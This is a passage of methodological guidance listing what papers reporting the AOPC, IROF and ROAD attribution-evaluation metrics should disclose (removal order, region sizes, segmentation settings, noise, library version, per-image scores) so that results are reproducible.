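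A paper that reports AOPC, IROF or ROAD should also give the order of removal, the size of the regions, the number of steps, the total share of the image removed, the treatment of ties and the score for a random order. For AOPC, it should add the distribution of the random colours and the number of repetitions. For IROF, it should add the segmentation algorithm and its settings, including the number of segments. For ROAD, it should add the weights of the neighbouring pixels, the amount of noise and the shares of pixels removed at which it measured accuracy. A program that labels its output ROAD but returns the change in confidence after noisy linear imputation computes a different quantity from the accuracy that Rong and colleagues defined.

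If a software library computed the score, its name and version belong in the paper too, because its defaults determine every setting the researchers did not choose. Publishing the code and each image's score would also let others recompute the average, test the differences between methods and check whether a few images account for the result.
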